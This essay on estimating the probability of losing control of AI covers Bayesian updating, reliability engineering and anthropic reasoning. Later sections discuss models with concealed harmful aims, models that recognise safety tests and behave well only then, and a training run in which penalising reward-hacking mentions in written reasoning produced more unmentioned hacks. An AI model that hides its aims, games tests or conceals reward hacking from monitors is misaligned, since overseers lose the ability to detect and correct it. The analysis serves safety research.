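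If each of the four stories has a 50% probability of success once the earlier ones have failed, the probability that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. That probability is 66% if each story's chance of success is 10%, and 0.01% if it is 90%. Moderate disagreements about each story therefore lead to very large disagreements about the combined probability.

The formula is correct even if the stories are not independent, as long as each probability takes the earlier failures into account, which is hard to do by intuition. Suppose the world is equally likely to be one in which every safeguard fails 90% of the time or one in which every safeguard fails 10% of the time. Someone asked about each story separately would correctly say 50%. But the probability that all four fail is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, or 33%. The first story's failure is evidence that we are in the more dangerous world, so the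 probability that the second also fails is 82%, not 50%.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. If alignment has failed, only the second kind is left, so the probability that oversight succeeds drops from 50% to 25%. The probability of doom rises by half, to 9.4%. Adding a third kind of oversight, which depends on a ban, raises it to 10.4%.

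These figures depend on how one divides up oversight, and Grossi acknowledges that giving equal probability to possibilities one knows nothing about is controversial. The 25% also depends on assuming that oversight without aligned AI is no more likely in worlds where alignment has failed than in general. Someone who had considered all this before choosing 50% for oversight would have no reason to change it, so the criticism applies to people who chose 50% without asking what oversight would still be available after alignment had failed.

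Grossi also points out that trying to follow one story can weaken another. If governments tried and failed to ban research, experts might have fallen behind by the time a powerful system appeared and have only outdated methods for overseeing it.

### Stories nobody has thought of

If the list of routes to survival is incomplete, the estimate of doom is too high instead. One more route with a 50% probability of success would lower the original 6.25% to 3.1%, and four more would lower it to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that without a way to judge how many unknown routes there are, nobody can give a sensible number or even a range for the probability of doom, only a number conditional on some assumption about those routes.

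Dung, another philosopher commenting on the survival stories, describes one that fits the list poorly, in which many superhuman systems exist, some of them hostile, and each prevents the others from taking over. Dung argues that estimating the probability of doom from survival stories gives an upper bound, because anyone using this method may overlook ways to survive. Adding up the probabilities of particular disasters gives a lower bound, because the list will miss some disasters. The true probability should lie between the two. If the lower bound exceeded the upper one, at least one estimate would be wrong.

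In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on the list.

The comparison with party guests is weaker than it looks, because people have often seen guests miss parties and know why, but nobody has yet seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI or fail to. The upper bound is also reliable only if the probabilities for the listed stories are right. A forecaster who gives each story 50% and ignores what the stories have in common may get a figure that is too low, and the stories left off the list may not cancel that error.

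### How a survey gave 1.6%

One entrant in a prize contest on AI risk tried to account for uncertainty about each step of a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The steps include whether alignment is hard and whether a power-seeking system could go on to disempower humanity. Forty-two readers of online forums concerned with such risks gave a probability for each step. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%, but the entrant's headline figure was 1.6%.

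To reach the 1.6% estimate, the entrant created 5,000 imaginary respondents by choosing a real person's answer at random for each step. Each imaginary respondent's overall probability is the product of these answers. One very low answer makes the product tiny, and high answers cannot offset it because multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged. About half the imaginary respondents therefore ended up below 3%, while a few were above 50%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of their odds, calculated by multiplying all 5,000 odds together and taking the 5,000th root.

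Critics objected to this way of averaging. If the imaginary respondents stand for possible states of the world, the total-probability formula requires an ordinary weighted average, which is about 9.6%. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the total, so the total cannot be 1.6%.

Geometric averaging can also make a person's probabilities contradict one another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then a second coin, which lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with both equally likely. The chance that both coins land heads is either 1% or 49%, so the probability is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9%, and it also gives 9% for heads followed by tails. One of these two outcomes happens whenever the first coin lands heads, so their probabilities should add up to 50%, but they add up to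 18%. A person who used the 9% figure would refuse a bet that wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise, though its expected gain is $5.

The entrant defended the method by arguing that geometric averages of odds have done well in tests of pooling different people's forecasts. They are a reasonable way to summarise the views of several experts, but that doesn't mean one person who is unsure which of several worlds is real should average the risks in those worlds the same way.

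Mixing different people's answers causes a separate problem. Suppose an optimist gives 10% for each of the six steps and a pessimist gives 99%. Multiplying the steps gives totals of one in a million and 94%, with an ordinary average of 47%. If we instead create imaginary respondents by picking one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the ordinary average falls to 2.6%. Almost all of these respondents are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others, unlike either real person. In the actual survey, multiplying each person's own answers gave an ordinary average of 17.3%, compared with 9.6% after mixing, though missing answers may explain some of the difference. Much of the apparent reduction in risk came from treating each person's answers as unrelated to one another.

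The entrant was right that an average can hide two very different kinds of world and that finding out which kind is real would be valuable. Readers could accept this without accepting 1.6% as a betting probability.

### A narrow interval from uncertain inputs

A simulation posted in June 2026 estimated a 12.8% probability of losing control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It used a bow-tie diagram, a tool from industrial safety engineering that shows the causes of an accident on the left, the accident in the middle and its consequences on the right, with barriers along the paths between them.

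The diagram has six causes, including recursive self-improvement, deceptive alignment and deliberate misuse. Each has a starting probability, and each barrier against it has a probability of failing. For deceptive alignment, the central values are

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

where the last three numbers are the failure probabilities of training that keeps a model open to correction, of tools for inspecting and monitoring it, and of other alignment techniques. Adding up the six paths gives about 12.4%. To get an interval, a computer drew every input at random from a range around its central value and repeated the calculation 1,000 times.

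Estimates in published surveys of experts vary much more widely than the simulation's interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The interval is narrow because the computer drew each input independently. In a typical run, some of the 6 starting probabilities and 17 barrier values are too high and others too low, and most of the errors cancel out. But if alignment is harder than expected, or AI more capable, many of the inputs will be too low at the same time.

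Setting every input to the most favourable value in its published range gives 4.3%, and setting every input to the least favourable gives 30%. These are extremes, and a sensible 90% interval would be narrower. But in the simulation's own sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities together gave results from 8.2% to 17.9%, a range three times as wide as the published interval.

An analyst could shrink the interval without learning anything. Splitting each cause into four similar ones, each with a quarter of the probability and the same relative uncertainty, would make the interval about half as wide because more of the errors would cancel.

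The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the diagram itself, which might omit a cause or include a barrier that nobody builds. Some of the ranges rest on little evidence. For example, one source for the failure rate of AI containment was a series of role-playing games in which a person playing the AI sometimes persuaded another player to release it.

The total-probability formula can include such doubts. Suppose a reader has a 50% credence that the diagram is roughly right, 25% that the true risk is around 2%, and 25% that it is around 40%. The reader's overall probability is 17%, not far from the published figure, but the reader's 90% interval would have to include both 2% and 40%. The simulation's interval measures only how far the total would move if the diagram were correct and its inputs were wrong in unrelated ways.

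### Treating catastrophes as a Poisson process

Insurers often use the same Poisson model for disasters that Rougier and colleagues used for super-eruptions. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from such a model for AI catastrophes. In a compound Poisson process, each event also causes a loss of random size. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

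where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. Carpenter and colleagues call this version simplistic and go on to a more general one.

Like the 5% calculation, the simple version wrongly treats the rate as known. Suppose instead that AI catastrophes occur at a rate of either one per 100 years or one per 10 years, and that the two rates are equally likely. Using the average rate gives a 42% probability of at least one catastrophe in the next decade, while averaging the probabilities for the two rates gives the correct figure of 36%. But an insurer who used the average rate would underestimate the probability of several catastrophes in the same decade, because if the higher rate is the true one, every policy is exposed to it. Contagion of the kind Vaid observed would bunch catastrophes together even more.

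A Poisson process suits events that can happen more than once, such as large accidents from which people recover. Permanent loss of control could happen only once, so only its timing would matter, and the losses that followed would not be separate draws from one distribution.

Carpenter and colleagues are more concerned about the loss distribution, which nobody can specify without some idea of what could go wrong. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of imagined catastrophes and a second, independent group estimate their probabilities and costs. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

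This would lengthen the list of known possibilities. It is also expected to temper both excessive fear and complacency, because a vivid story may look improbable once an underwriter has to price it. The underwriters' figures would still be credences. If they all relied on the same mistaken view of how hard alignment is, every price would reflect that mistake, however many scenarios they covered.

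## Updating on a record of safe operation

People tend to think an AI system is safer the longer it runs without a catastrophe. Whether they are right depends on what their original probability referred to, just as the risk over 60 months did. The table gives four hypotheses that all start at 5% and shows how each figure should change as months pass without a catastrophe.

| What the 5% refers to | At the start | After 6 clean months | After 60 clean months |
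|---|---|---|---|
| A known, constant chance of disaster each month | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The expected chance of disaster each month, when the real chance is constant but unknown | 5% | 3.8% | 1.25% |
| Credence that the system is dangerous, if danger would show in half of all months | 5% | 0.08% | almost 0 |
| Credence in concealed misalignment that cannot yet succeed | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the monthly chance of disaster is known, months without one don't change the chance for the next month, just as ten heads from a coin known to be fair don't change the chance of heads on the eleventh toss. But few people could be that certain of the chance. A system with a 5% monthly chance of disaster has only a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 months without one. Someone who started with 90% credence in that 5% chance and 10% credence that the system was completely safe would, after 60 months without a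 disaster, have 71% credence that it was safe and put the chance of disaster in the next month at about 1.5%.

For the unknown chance, the table uses a Beta distribution, a standard curve for spreading credence over the possible values of a probability. Two numbers set its shape. The average of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b), so Beta(1, 19) starts at 1/20, or 5%. Each month with a disaster would add one to a, and each clean month adds one to b:

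expected chance after n clean months = 1 / (20 + n)

After 60 clean months this is 1/80, or 1.25%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies the same rule to failures of driving systems but starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely and has an average of 50%. Sixty clean months would bring that down to 1/62, or 1.6%, so two people who started with averages of 5% and 50% would end up close together. A more settled opinion changes less: Beta(10, 190) also averages 5% but is more concentrated around that figure, and 60 clean months lower its average only to 3.8%.

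In the next row, the 5% is a credence in a fixed fact. A safe system never shows danger, and a dangerous one gets through a month without showing it half the time, so each clean month halves the odds that the system is dangerous:

posterior odds = (1/19) × (1/2)⁶ = 1/1,216

That is a credence of about 0.08%. This 5% was never the probability of trouble in the first month, which was 2.5%.

A model with concealed misalignment behaves well while misbehaving would fail, and a harmless model also behaves well. A clean month has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of concealed misalignment stay at 1 to 19 however many months pass. But a misaligned model might sometimes give itself away. If it did so in 1% of months, 60 clean months would lower the credence in concealed misalignment from 5% to 2.8%.

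A realistic 5% probability of losing control might be split evenly between danger that would show in the AI's behaviour and danger that would not. Six months without bad behaviour then reduce it to 2.6%. More clean months would not lower it further, because nearly all the remaining probability is in concealed misalignment. A company that cites the absence of bad behaviour therefore needs to say which kind of danger this evidence counts against.

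### What failure-free testing proves

Software engineers have had this problem for decades. A program fails when an input happens to trigger a design fault that has been there since the program was written, not because it has worn out.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much failure-free testing can prove about very low failure rates. The best-known requirement for such a rate is for civil aircraft, whose critical systems should fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that only just met the standard would have about a 10% probability of failing at least once.

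Suppose a program has a constant but unknown failure rate λ, and that testers have run it for t₀ hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini begin by giving every possible rate equal weight. A clean run of t₀ hours has probability exp(−λt₀), so they multiply each rate's weight by that amount, which favours low rates. Averaging the probability of surviving a further t hours over the new weights gives

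P(no failure in a further t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91% probability of running another 100 hours without one, 50% for another 1,000, and 0.1% for another million. The testers would need a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, before the program had an even chance of running another billion without one. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

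Littlewood and Strigini concede that equal weights are unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. But when they allowed for such knowledge, almost all the confidence had to come from it rather than from the test. In their example, a tester wants a 50% probability that the program will survive a million hours, after seeing it run for only 1,000 hours without failure. Under one prior that gives this result, the probability was already 46% before the test began, and the 1,000 hours added only four percentage points.

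Fixing faults as they appear has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system whose engineers fixed faults this way. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that are easy to trigger show up early, and those that remain are rarely triggered. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

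A repair may also fail or add a new fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assume the repair changed nothing, than to start counting again from zero. The same advice would apply to a developer who retrains a model after an incident.

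The number of clean runs can also exaggerate the evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a system slightly worse than the standard requires, whose runs all succeed or fail together. If the first run succeeds, the rest will too, so a thousand successes provide no more evidence than one. An AI agent that has spent five years on similar office tasks may have a record like this.

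### The probability of perfection

A long clean record might instead mean that the program has no critical faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish this possibility from a low failure rate. They use one number for the chance that a program fails on a randomly selected demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act, such as a reactor overheating. They use another for the probability that the program is "not perfect", where a perfect program never fails critically however long it runs.

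A finished program either is perfect or isn't, and an assessor who is unsure which has a credence. Littlewood and Rushby nevertheless treat the probability of imperfection as a chance. They imagine that the development process draws a program at random from all those it could have produced, and the assessor's credences are then about how often the process produces an imperfect one. Likewise, the probability of a hidden aim can be a credence about a particular trained model or the chance that the training process produces a model with such an aim.

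A clean record justifies a much stronger prediction of safe operation when the assessor is already confident that the program has no faults. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, n clean hours give only a 9% probability that the next 10n hours will also be clean. An assessor who was 95% confident beforehand that the program had no faults can put that probability at 96% or more, whatever the failure rate would be if there were faults. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use this effect to explain how safety-critical software can enter service before anyone has watched it for long enough. Operators can also start on a small scale and expand as the clean record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, called "confidence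 bootstrapping", in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious estimate of the probability of getting through the next period without a failure.

Nearly all of the 96% comes from the 95%, which the assessor must justify in some other way. For simple software, engineers can examine the design and prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby think that this requires a nearly complete understanding of how a component behaves, and that nobody can have such an understanding of machine learning. If they are right, an AI developer has no good grounds for the 95% and is left with something closer to the 9%.

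### A simple guard around a complex system

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) therefore object to the shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They would trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can check.

The model for this is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might plausibly be perfect.

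Engineers can't just multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other. But no input is hard for a perfect backup. Littlewood and Rushby show that, if the two probabilities are known,

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is imperfect)

In practice assessors don't know these values, and whatever makes them doubt one system may make them doubt the other. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate probability for mistakes common to both systems. With plausible values for a well-designed pair, the total is

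0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002

or 1 in 50,000. Half of it comes from the possibility of a common mistake, so improving either system alone could never do better than halve the total.

The product relies on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does. This suits AI, because a deceptive model might look for a flaw in the backup and act only once it had found one. But random testing, which can show that a reactor's software fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, can't show how often a model would attempt something harmful if the model behaves well whenever it might be under test. A cautious assessor would therefore replace the other factor, 0.001, with 1, which would raise the total to about 1%.

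A perfect guard may also guard against the wrong thing. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The fuel computer in charge had worked out the right commands for the pumps but could not send them. Another component could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a flaw in the designers' criteria for a healthy fuel computer, and they recommend that monitors check properties of the whole aircraft, such as whether each tank holds enough fuel. Such a property is much harder to write for loss of control, because a guard would have to recognise every way a model might get out of people's control.

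### New models and new access

Every record of safe operation comes from a particular system in particular conditions. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) count retraining a model or sending a self-driving car to a new city as a change of context. They complain that assessors usually keep all the old evidence after such a change or throw it all away.

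Their alternative starts from the assessor's confidence that the new context is no worse than the old one. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through a city's winter, and the assessor wants to support the claim that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. The assessor begins 80% confident that the failure probability in each season is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, partly because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Many priors fit these few beliefs, so the team calculates the lowest confidence in the claim that any of them would give.

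With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. The winter record helps about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. More winter driving eventually stops helping, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is like winter.

The car and its software stayed the same in this example, but AI developers change their systems, often several times a year. Suppose a developer releases a new model every four months, and the monthly chance of disaster for each new model has the same prior, Beta(1, 19). Four months without a disaster lower the expected monthly chance from 5% to 4.2%, and then the next release returns it to 5%. Over five years of such releases it would never fall as low as 4%, whereas five years without a disaster using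 one model would lower it to 1.25%.

Successive models do share methods, so some of the record should carry over as evidence about the method. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of evidence for software. If a development method has produced n successes in n attempts, and the assessor had no earlier opinion about it, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten safe models in a row would therefore leave a probability of 1 in 12 that the next one is unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar software products are.

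Greater capability makes "no worse than before" a doubtful assumption for AI. A new model might be less likely than the last one to have harmful aims and still be more dangerous, because it would be better able to act on them. New access can also make a model more dangerous, even if its weights stay the same. Suppose a model has run for 60 clean months with no way to do serious harm, and there is still a 5% credence that it is misaligned and waiting. Its developer now gives it control of the company's servers. If a misaligned model would have a 50% chance of using that access to cause a disaster within a month, the probability of disaster in the coming month is 2.5%, the same as it would be with no record at all.

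### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Nobody can observe a history that includes human extinction, because it leaves no survivors. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate extinction risks from past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate them. The "shadow" is the set of these unobservable histories.

In their main example, as Thomas (2024) reconstructs it in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a planet has a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting before each generation, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The probability of an eruption that life survives is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, and the probability of no eruption is 50%. So 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11, of the generations that survive follow an eruption. Survivors who check the geological record should expect to find eruptions in about 9% of generations, although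 the real chance is 5.5 times as high. It seems to follow that they should adjust the observed frequency upwards.

Thomas objects that the adjustment leaves out the evidence of survival itself. If eruptions were that frequent, life would almost certainly have ended long before. Suppose a planet has survived 11 generations with a single eruption, and compare a 1 in 2 chance of eruption per generation with a 1 in 11 chance. The probability of surviving that long is 0.14% at the higher chance and 39% at the lower one, which favours the lower by about 280 to 1. Given survival, exactly one eruption is about four times as probable at the higher chance. Together, these favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin tosses would provide exactly the same evidence about the chance of heads. The evidence from survival therefore cancels the bias that the adjustment was meant to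 correct, and the observed frequency is a fair guide to the real one.

The rival intuition comes from cases like a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish in it learns nothing about small ones. Likewise, the argument goes, people who could only have found a past without extinction learn nothing from finding one. Thomas replies that the size of the holes doesn't normally depend on which fish are in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish there, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish. Survival is like this second net, because a planet's chance of surviving depends on how often disasters strike it.

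To test whether an observer's own survival matters, Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill who studies the Earth from a safe distance. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so her survival doesn't limit which histories she can observe, and she should take a long period without a fatal eruption as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should lead them to different conclusions about how common fatal eruptions are.

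Thomas applies the same criticism to Tegmark and Bostrom, whose correction to the safety case for the RHIC accelerator relied on this kind of reasoning. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that disasters able to destroy every planet in a region of space happen there less than once in 2.5 billion years on average. Counting the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence makes such disasters look even rarer, at less than once in 4.5 billion years.

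This depends on the disputed premise that people should match their credences to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. On some views, learning which person one is counts as evidence for worlds with fewer people, which can make one's credences differ from the known chances. Thomas answers that ordinary reasoning about a coin should not require a theory of how the toss will affect the future population.

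If Thomas is right, the table's figures hold even for a disaster that would have killed whoever was keeping the record, so the estimate of an unknown monthly chance still falls from 5% to 1.25% after 60 clean months. If survival gave no evidence about disasters that nobody survives, the estimate would stay at 5%. The dispute does not affect the probability of concealed misalignment that cannot yet succeed. Even Jill would keep that at 5%, because a misaligned model and a harmless one would have looked the same from Mars.

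## Updating on evidence about the fixed facts

No record of trouble-free operation, however long, can reveal concealed misalignment, but research might. Researchers can test a model in situations where a harmful aim ought to show, look for such an aim in its internal workings, or train small models in different ways to see which methods go wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of any such result as evidence depends only on its likelihood ratio. If an experiment would have come out the same way whether alignment was easy or hard, its result should not change anyone's credence.

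### What a passed safety test is worth

The company in the earlier example gave its newly trained model a 20.5% probability of having a hidden harmful aim, the average of 1% if alignment is easy and 40% if it is hard. It now runs a safety test that a model with a hidden aim fails 90% of the time and a harmless model fails 5% of the time.

The model passes. That result had a probability of 0.10 if the model has a hidden aim and 0.95 if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.105:

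posterior odds = (0.205 / 0.795) × 0.105 = 0.027

The pass lowers the credence in a hidden aim to 2.6%, but it is much weaker evidence about alignment difficulty. The probability of a pass was 94% if alignment is easy and still 61% if it is hard, because even then most runs don't produce a hidden aim. The credence that alignment is hard falls only from 50% to 39%, and the probability that the next run produces a hidden aim falls from 20.5% to 16%.

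Now suppose a model with a hidden aim recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. Its probability of passing rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the likelihood ratio of a pass is now 0.86, close to 1.

| | Model cannot recognise the test | Model recognises it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a model with a hidden aim passes | 10% | 82% |
| Credence in a hidden aim after a pass | 2.6% | 18% |
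| Credence in a hidden aim after a failure | 82% | 48% |
| Credence that alignment is hard after a pass | 39% | 49% |
| Credence that alignment is hard after a failure | 87% | 67% |

A failure loses value too, because more of the failures are now accidents by harmless models.

Making the test stricter would hardly help. Even if it caught every hidden aim when the model failed to recognise the test, a pass would leave a credence of 17.8%, compared with 18.2% before. It would help much more to make the test harder to distinguish from real use. If the model recognised it only 40% of the time, a pass would lower the credence to 11%.

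Testers seldom know how often a model recognises their tests, and a small doubt about this matters more as the model passes more tests. Suppose the company is 90% sure that its model can't recognise the tests and 10% sure that it recognises them 80% of the time. After the model passes three otherwise independent tests, the company's credence that it has a hidden aim should be 1.7%. If the company had been certain that the model couldn't recognise the tests, its credence should be 0.03%.

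People may also misjudge how strong the evidence from such results is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) used a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets, and found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If safety researchers do the same, they will take too much comfort when a model passes a test it can recognise and too little when it passes one it can't.

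### How training can spoil a signal

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. How much developers learn depends on whether a model that misbehaves also mentions it in its reasoning, and training can change whether it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking reached the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%.

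Suppose a reviewer thinks that one solution in five is a hack and that honest solutions never mention hacking. At the start of training, a solution whose reasoning doesn't mention hacking has a 2.7% probability of being a hack. By the end of training, the probability for such a solution is 8.3%. A reviewer who tracked only the hacking terms would conclude that hacking had fallen by more than half.

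The three figures measure different things. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, the growth in silent hacks would have reduced the number of openly discussed ones by only about 10%. Much of the 61% drop may therefore come from shorter or milder wording. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, though the evidence is a comparison between two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

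The same problem affects any signal that developers train against. If a company retrained its model until it passed the safety test above, the retraining might remove the hidden aim, or it might teach the model to recognise the test. The company could not tell which had happened from another pass on the same test.

### Today's credence and tomorrow's

Before running a test, the company can already work out what it would believe after each result. Those possible future credences, weighted by the probability of each result, must average out to its present one:

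credence now = Σ P(result) × credence after that result

In the example, the model has a 77.6% probability of passing the original test, which would lower the company's credence in a hidden aim to 2.6%, and a 22.4% probability of failing, which would raise that credence to 82%. The average of the two credences, weighted by these probabilities, is 20.5%, the same as the company's credence before the test. If the average were different, the company would be ignoring something it already knew.

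The rule allows people to predict the direction of a change. The company should be 78% confident that its credence is about to fall. The less likely rise would be large enough to balance the likely fall, as with the impact probability of 2024 YR4.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to worry about AI. He noticed that many people became much more worried about existential risk whenever an impressive model such as GPT-4 came out. That makes sense if the model was better than they had expected, but if they had expected it to be that good, they should have been just as worried beforehand.

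Carlsmith's example was GPT-6, then years away. Someone thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should therefore be

0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.42

A person's current probability of losing control of AI should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they think there is an 80% chance that a model will arrive that would raise their probability to 50%, and they would otherwise say 10%, they should say 42% today. They can still expect to rise to 50%, but someone who says 10% today and jumps to 50% when the model arrives has broken the rule.

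Carlsmith blames inconsistent risk estimates on a gap between abstract belief and gut feeling. Someone asked in advance might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. They might therefore agree that, if it does, they will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if catastrophe follows. When the scary smart model arrives and their gut reacts, they raise their estimate to 50%. They now think the ticket is worth $50, but they have sold it for $30.

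Carlsmith admits to a mistake of this sort. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if such systems are built. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant if faced with machines that outperformed people at science, strategy and persuasion, and soon more than doubled the estimate.

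The rule also limits the probability a person can give to becoming much more worried. If their credence is p and they think there is a probability q that it will rise to x times p, those cases contribute q × x × p to the average of their possible future credences. That contribution can't exceed p, so q can't exceed 1/x. A superforecaster who accepts the tournament's median of 0.38% for extinction by AI should think there is at most a 3.8% chance of ever reaching 10%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% certain of disaster should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

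Some people with low estimates should expect to grow more worried. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boater who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down the river, and a 10% chance that the waterfall, if it exists, is big enough to kill. The risk of death is therefore 8%. A mile down, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. The boater is 80% sure of seeing no sign, and the risk will then be 10%. Likewise, someone who thinks that very advanced AI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, should expect their worry to rise slightly as it approaches. But a boater who starts at 8% can't predictably rise to 50%.

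Carlsmith stresses that real people don't have a complete set of future credences in their heads. Someone forced to give the probability that a potato will be the next US president might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a moment later, one in 10⁴⁰. By the 1/x limit, the second answer should have been almost impossible, but the person has simply guessed twice. An old estimate of AI risk may also have been badly thought out, in which case the right response is to drop it, even if the jump breaks the rule. The rule can show that two credences are inconsistent, but not which one was the mistake.

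### How much a credence should move

A credence might also swing back and forth. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out how much of this to expect from a person who follows Bayes' rule. They measured movement by squaring each change in the credence and adding up the squares. If the person eventually learns the answer, the expected total depends only on the starting credence p:

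expected sum of squared changes = p(1 − p)

The next credence must equal the present one on average, so the expected square of the change equals the expected square of the next credence minus the square of the present one. When these differences are added over all the steps, the intermediate squares cancel, which leaves the expected square of the final credence minus p², where p is the starting credence. The final credence is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its average is p. The expected squared changes therefore add up to p − p².

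If the probability starts at 10%, the expected total of its squared changes is 0.09. If the answer comes all at once, the probability has a 90% chance of falling to zero, a squared change of 0.01, and a 10% chance of rising to 1, a squared change of 0.81. Weighted by their chances, these average 0.09. The expected total is the same if the answer comes in a thousand small pieces.

Suppose a forecaster's P(doom) goes from 10% to 50% after a frightening demonstration and returns to 10% a month later. The two squared changes add up to 0.32, more than three times the total expected over the life of the question. The 1/x limit allows at most a 20% chance of getting from 10% to 50%. Applied to the probability of avoiding doom, it allows at most a 5 in 9 chance of coming back, so the round trip has a probability of at most 11%. One such swing might be bad luck, but two have a probability of at most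 1.2%, so a forecaster who makes two is probably overreacting to news. Augenblick and Rabin also show that, from a 10% start, total movement above 1.64 (about five of these round trips) has at most a 5% probability, whatever the evidence is like.

Because the changes are squared, small ones add little to the total, and it would take 900 moves of one percentage point to reach 0.09. The measure is also insensitive near zero. Carlsmith's move from 5% to a little over 10% adds only about 0.003. The 1/x limit, under which that move had at most a 50% chance, is a more sensitive check for such small probabilities.

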